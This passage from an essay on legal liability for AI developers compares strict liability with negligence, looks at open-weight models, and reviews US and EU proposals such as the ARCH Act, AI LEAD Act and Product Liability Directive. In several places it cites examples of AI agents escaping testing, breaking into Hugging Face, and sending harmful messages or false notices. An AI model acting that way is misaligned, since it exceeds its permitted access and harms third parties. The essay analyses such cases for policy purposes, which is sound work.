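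The threshold could instead apply to the harm that occurred, so that a developer would be strictly liable for any accident that did more than $1 billion of damage. This would handle unforeseen failures better than a list of capabilities, because nobody would have to classify the model's abilities in advance, and the developer would be liable even if the accident came from an ability that no tester had imagined.

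A damage threshold works less well for misuse. If a criminal used an e-mail model to spread malware that did $2 billion of damage, the harm would exceed the threshold even though the model's capability was ordinary. A statute could avoid this by excluding deliberate misuse, but that would also exempt a developer whose model helped a terrorist design a pathogen.

A high threshold also excludes most of the people strict liability would help. The losses of the shopkeepers whose premises flooded after the false maintenance notice would be far below $1 billion, so they would again have to prove negligence. And a developer worth $300 million would be strictly liable only for accidents it could not fully pay for. A lower threshold would reduce both problems but cover more of the everyday accidents it was meant to exclude.

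Ramakrishnan's objection is much weaker against strict liability for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot urging a user to kill himself, because few useful abilities depend on such behaviour. His behavioural malfunction rule is meant to cover the same cases under negligence law.

### Liability or regulation?

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, so they might prevent a disaster that no company could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore see tort law as a supplement to regulation and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They think tort law is still useful because courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and because dozens of courts would be harder to lobby than one agency. But they consider it less effective at preventing unforeseen failures, because the companies most willing to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers,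 and the threat of liability does little to restrain a company that does not expect an accident.

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance. He compares AI with climate change, where a tax works well because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same harm whoever emits it. Nobody can measure the risk from a training run that way, but when an AI system hurts someone, the harm can often be traced to a developer. He also prefers strict liability to safety rules because it gives companies a reason to invent better precautions and doesn't require people to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. He wants legislatures to set the liability rules early because judges would take too long. He accepts that liability works poorly against foreign developers or if governments take over AI development.

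Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law. He argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that people have not yet settled what they expect of AI companies, that judges without technical training could shape the industry in unintended ways, and that small developers cannot afford to follow different rules in 50 states. Weil replies that strict liability has no safety rules for companies to follow, so the incentive is the same everywhere. This is only partly true, because states already disagree about which activities are abnormally dangerous and when another person's act ends liability. The worry about judges' expertise applies more to negligence, where the court must decide how a reasonable AI company would have behaved.

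The policy writer Dean Ball objects mainly to liability for misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if its lines start a fire. He also imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the owner were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would sell the water. Ball argues that intelligence has so many uses that it is hard to say what its developer could not have foreseen. He therefore thinks a foreseeability test gives AI companies too little protection, while advocates of strict liability think it gives them too much.

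The comparison with the telephone is weaker for a model that carries out the fraud itself than for one that answers questions. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, so his main objection does not apply to the case where the argument for strict liability is strongest.

Ball also has broader practical objections to tort liability. He reports that only about half the money from American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it is the most to blame. He would let government-licensed private bodies certify developers that meet high safety standards. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly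 negligent.

In an essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball also proposes that AI companies and their business customers divide risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with either group. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but someone would have to make the companies offer it.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that lawmakers should build on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. But by 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate the risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work. Liability can discourage such investigation, and it can make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer that already faces a ruinous lawsuit has little left to lose, so it may rush out a more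 powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose the harm it caused, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent evaluators. These rules would not require anyone to name the hazard in advance, an advantage over most safety regulation. A regulator would still have to decide how much investigation is enough, as a court would under a duty to search.

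### Open-weight models

The conflict between harm and externalised benefits is hardest to resolve when a developer publishes a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model, small companies can build on it without paying, and the few large developers have less control over the market. But the developer earns little from the people who benefit. It also cannot monitor how people use the model, and criminals can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

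Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $8 million indirectly, bring other people $200 million of benefits and do $50 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $42 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private even though the benefits would far exceed the harm. But if victims could trace only one attack in ten to the model, the developer would expect to pay $5 million and would publish. It would also expect to pay $5 million, and would publish, if the model would do $500 million of harm and victims could trace one attack in a hundred, although the harm would then far exceed the benefits. Strict liability could therefore suppress a useful open model or fail to stop a dangerous one, depending on how well victims can trace attacks.

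Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict for open-weight models. A developer can always control a model better by keeping the weights to itself, so a plaintiff can always name a safer alternative. This overstates the law, because a court deciding whether the release was reasonable can also consider the benefits of openness. But it may describe how juries would behave, since they would see the injured person and not the thousands of people who had used the model safely. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change as models improved.

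Weil is more willing to make the developer pay. He thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if it published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. He accepts that liability could not cover a less direct harm, in which Chinese developers learn from Meta's model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model injures someone, so he thinks some direct regulation of open models may be needed.

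Most of this dispute concerns misuse, but open weights also make unforeseen failures harder to deal with, because other people may change the model before it fails. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the developer should not have to pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to expect carelessness. With published weights, thousands of strangers could make such changes without the developer knowing. A statute could limit strict liability to failures of the original model, though the parties would then argue about whether the original model or the changes caused the harm.

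A developer cannot correct or recall published weights after the first accident, so it has to take nearly all its precautions before release. It could first give the weights to selected researchers, or let the operators of critical systems use the model to find and repair weaknesses in those systems. Strict liability would encourage such a trial if the developer expected that victims could trace the harm to its model. If not, a regulator could require the trial without knowing what it would reveal.

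## What laws have been proposed?

Several proposed laws would let people sue an AI developer without proving that it was careless, but under most of them foreseeability still matters to some extent. None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. The European Union has adopted a new product liability law that covers software and applies from December 9, but it gives companies a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect.

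Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes two main disputes. One is whether developers should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The other is how to divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud company, the business that customised the agent and the user.

### The ARCH Act

The most far-reaching proposal is the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act, a model state bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under the Third Restatement, a judge must find that an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk before treating it as abnormally dangerous. Under the ARCH Act, the legislature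 would decide that question in advance.

Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months

The Act covers disruption of infrastructure even if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so it could apply to losses outside the common law rule on physical harm.

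Plaintiffs can count deaths and injuries from one event or from everything a developer's models did over any 12 months. The second method could extend strict liability to ordinary mistakes. If the 100 deaths in the earlier medical chatbot example happened within a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of them. If only 99 patients died, their families would have to rely on existing law. A family suing alone would also have to prove that the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths, which may be harder than proving negligence in its own case.

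The thresholds also distort incentives. Suppose an accident would cause $1.1 billion of property damage, and an emergency shutdown would limit it to $950 million. The shutdown prevents $150 million of harm but saves the developer $1.1 billion of liability under the Act. A further precaution that prevented the remaining $950 million of damage would not reduce the developer's liability under the Act, although the victims could still sue for negligence.

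The Act applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), a figure that each state could change. The model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing harm on a catastrophic scale. A model can meet the second condition even if nobody knew it was capable of such harm, so a catastrophe would itself prove the capability. A parent company with day-to-day control over the AI work also counts as a developer, which would make it harder for a company to protect its assets by moving dangerous tests into a subsidiary.

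Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives as its main practical argument that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. This is a good reason to make proof easier, but Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would also do so while keeping negligence. The better argument for strict liability is that some catastrophes might happen even if the developer took reasonable care.

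Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. California's existing law rules out only the argument about autonomy. The developer might still try to limit the kinds of harm it has to pay for. The bill calls the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", which could bring in the limit on liability under which the mink rancher lost in *Foster*. If the escaped agent's messages in the earlier example gave 600 people seizures, the developer would argue that it was not liable for them, just as the defendant in *Foster* was not liable for the dead mink. The victims would probably have the better argument, because the bill makes the developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" that its model causes.

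Liability is joint and several, so victims can collect full damages from any one developer in the "chain of development". If one frontier developer builds a model and another retrains it, the first may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first bears the whole loss. The Act exempts cloud companies, universities, end users and businesses that only use the model, but they remain subject to other laws.

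A developer is outside the chain if its contribution was too remote to be a "proximate cause", the traditional American term for a cause close enough to the harm to fall within the scope of liability. Courts often decide this by considering whether the harm was foreseeable. If a company's model failed in an unprecedented way after another developer retrained it, the company could therefore argue that its contribution was too remote because the failure was unforeseeable, even though unforeseeability would not be a separate defence.

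The clause on open weights explicitly reintroduces a foreseeability test. It makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years. The test would rarely protect a developer if terrorists used its model to build a biological weapon, because everyone in the industry has heard warnings about that. It would protect the developer if the model failed in a way nobody had imagined. A developer that kept the same model on its own servers would have to pay for that failure, with no five-year limit.

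Victims could argue that the general rule, which covers all catastrophic harm, also applies to published models. But that reading would make the special clause pointless, and American courts usually try to give every clause some effect. A limit on open-weight liability has a sensible purpose, since publishing a model can bring large benefits to people who pay nothing for it. Oddly, though, under this limit a company worried about unknown hazards could reduce its liability by choosing a kind of release it cannot reverse.

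The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers accidents during testing, where the common law argument for strict liability is strongest. The bill declares "development, training, and release" abnormally dangerous, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model does not qualify. The separate liability rule does not mention release and probably covers a model that escapes during testing, but a state could remove the doubt by changing "and" to "or".

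Another approach is to list the kinds of harm covered and set no threshold. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, recommends making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone hurt in a small attack could then rely on strict liability. But such a list includes only dangers people already know about, so it would not help the victims of the seizures.

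### Federal bills

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that those laws may not be strong enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that the main federal hacking statute, for instance, requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "yet no one could be liable under current law". This is a real possibility if the developer took reasonable care, but if it did not, the victim may have a negligence claim.

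Two Senate proposals are similar to negligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, Stanciuc reports. That could help a company like Hugging Face, which suffered no physical harm, but only if OpenAI had failed to impose a reasonable limit. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

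#### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The bill would create a federal product liability law for AI. Attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims could sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

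Drug and Device Law (2025), a product liability blog, lists four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Foreseeability matters to the first two. The text on congress.wiki requires a plaintiff with a design claim to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that warnings depend on foreseeable risks.

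The bill's strict liability claim could reach further. The bill defines an AI system to include almost any software that uses machine learning, so the company behind the noise-removal model could not escape the claim by arguing that software is a service rather than a product. The claim's wording resembles section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, whose comments set out the consumer expectations test. If courts applied that test, the claim might help the model's users. But judges might instead decide whether the danger was unreasonable by weighing known risks against benefits, and the users would then probably lose.

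It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that escapes during testing. The bill counts a company that makes an AI system for its own use as a "developer", which goes further than ordinary product liability. But Leake & Andersson describe the strict claim as covering defects present when the product was deployed, and a developer could argue that it had not yet deployed the model.

The bill could require a business that uses an AI system to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would protect victims of small or foreign developers, but it could leave a hospital or a shop paying for a defect it had no way of finding. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. This would benefit victims of past accidents, but developers could not have set their prices or taken precautions in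 response to the rule before it existed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a similar bill drafted for the states, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and set out factors for deciding whether a model is defective. It would cover some cases below the ARCH Act's thresholds, but victims would still have to prove a defect.

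#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by their AI agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care.

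That standard is strict, so it would help the shopkeepers in the flood example, who could not name a precaution that the developer had missed. It would help the seizure victims only if liability also extends to unforeseeable kinds of harm, which the strict rule in *Cambridge Water* excludes. Anyone turning the draft into a bill would need to address both points.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. The proposal is mainly regulatory. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block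 a dangerous model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. "Unintended" is broader than "unforeseeable". OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it could probably have foreseen a break-in. An unforeseeable failure is nearly always unintended too, so a rule covering unintended actions would apply without a court having to decide what the developer should have known.

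If a developer could avoid liability by proving that it had been careful, the rule would do little more than move the burden of proof in a negligence case. The reference to third parties fits Hugging Face and the people who received an escaped agent's messages, but a developer's own customers might have to rely on other law.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. The Act would let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could still pass the ARCH Act.

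### Rhode Island's bill

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, a 2025 bill that Weil helped design, would make the developer pay for harm from a model's conduct only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen that conduct. A victim would therefore have a stronger claim against the developer when the model's behaviour was more surprising to the user. The bill does not appear to have become law.

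The bill also requires that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, which in effect adds back another foreseeability requirement. The false maintenance notice would meet this requirement, because a person who sent one would have committed a deliberate wrong. But a person who wrote friendly letters to strangers, with no reason to think that letters could cause seizures, would not have committed a tort. The victims of the escaped agent would probably lose for the same reason. So would the users of the noise-removal model, since a sound engineer who processed their calls in the same way would not have been negligent.

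### Europe

#### The Parliament's 2020 proposal

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The request was not binding. Liability would have fallen on operators, including those who run a system day to day and those who control its features and supply its data and technical support. A frontier developer that provides a model through its own servers might well have counted as the second kind of operator. Operators could not have escaped liability by showing that they took care or that the system acted autonomously, but they could have relied on *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond their control.

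The Parliament's draft defined high risk partly as a potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". This definition is unusual because it treats unpredictability as a reason for liability. But the rule would have applied only to systems on an official list, so officials would have had to recognise the danger first. The Parliament suggested an exception for unlisted systems that had caused repeated incidents of serious harm, but this would have come too late for the first victims.

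The draft also limited compensation to €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from one operation of a system, and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Operators would have had to carry insurance for those amounts. Such low limits would have made the risk easy to insure, but would have given a company worth billions little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

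The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, kept liability based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These measures would have helped a plaintiff who could show that a developer had skipped required tests but not how this had led to the harmful output. They would not have helped if the developer had done nothing wrong. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it.

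#### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has replaced its 1985 directive on defective products with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but it does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer must pay if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

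Plaintiffs do not have to prove negligence, and in some cases the court will presume a defect, such as after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. This is similar to Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that the victim would prove a defect rather than negligence.

What European lawyers call the development-risk defence makes foreseeability relevant again. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company or its competitors knew. Unlike most of the employers in *Baker*, a manufacturer therefore could not rely on having average knowledge.

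A company also cannot rely on the defence merely by showing that it behaved reasonably. Suppose existing methods could have found a hidden flaw, but the search would have cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent. A developer that skipped the search would not be negligent under the Learned Hand formula, but it would still be liable under the directive because the flaw was discoverable.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered how much must be unknown before the defence in the 1985 directive applies. The case concerned patients infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find out which. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag of blood. On that reasoning, the developer of the truck-driving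 agent could not use the defence merely because it cannot predict on which trip the known fault will occur. Victims of more unusual failures might argue that everybody knows AI models misbehave in unexpected ways. A court could reply that this is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect. The same dispute over how broadly to describe a danger arises under the common law.

The users of the noise-removal model would probably lose at first, because no scientist could have discovered that the sound was harmful. But the company would lose the defence if the harm became discoverable while the model was still under its control. This matters for AI services, which companies often run and update for years, while published weights may leave the developer's control on the day of release. Member states can also limit the defence. Luxembourg and Finland excluded it altogether under the old directive,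 and the new one allows countries to keep such rules.

The directive leaves out many victims for other reasons. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. Damage to property used exclusively for business is also excluded, so the shopkeepers could not recover for their ruined stock. A tenant whose flat above one of the shops flooded might have a claim if the directive covered the product.

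#### The debate in autumn 2026

European politicians began discussing that gap again after the escaped-agent incidents of 2026. Several members of the European Parliament have spoken about weaknesses in current law, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the 2020 request. In an October interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said they worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large AI company's experiments cause harm.

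Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Jahangir reports that it was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Commission's powers may prevent some accidents, but a fine does not compensate a company whose systems an agent has damaged. A revived version of the 2022 proposal would help businesses prove fault, but only a law closer to the Parliament's 2020 request would compensate them when the developer had been careful.

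### Coverage of unforeseeable failures

The table shows how each text would probably treat the three kinds of unforeseeable failure for which negligence law gives victims little help. The flood, the seizures and the hearing damage described earlier are examples, one of each kind.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Known kind of harm by an unexpected route (flood) | New kind of harm from a dangerous activity (seizures) | Danger nobody suspected (hearing damage) |
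|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | Covered above the thresholds | Probably covered above the thresholds | Not covered, because the model has a single purpose |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not passed | Possibly covered by the strict claim, if the model counts as deployed | Possibly covered, on the same condition | Possibly covered, if courts follow consumers' expectations |
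| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft | Probably covered | Depends on whether the harm must be foreseeable | Probably not covered, because the model is not an agent |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Covered if taking care is no defence | Covered if taking care is no defence | Probably not covered, because it is not a frontier model |
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | Apparently not law | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
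| European Parliament's 2020 request | Never became law | Covered up to the limit, if the system was on the list | Covered up to the limit, if the system was on the list | Not covered before repeated serious incidents |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9 | Covered for individuals' private losses, if the product is on the market or in service and the defect was discoverable | Usually not covered | Usually not covered until the defect becomes discoverable |
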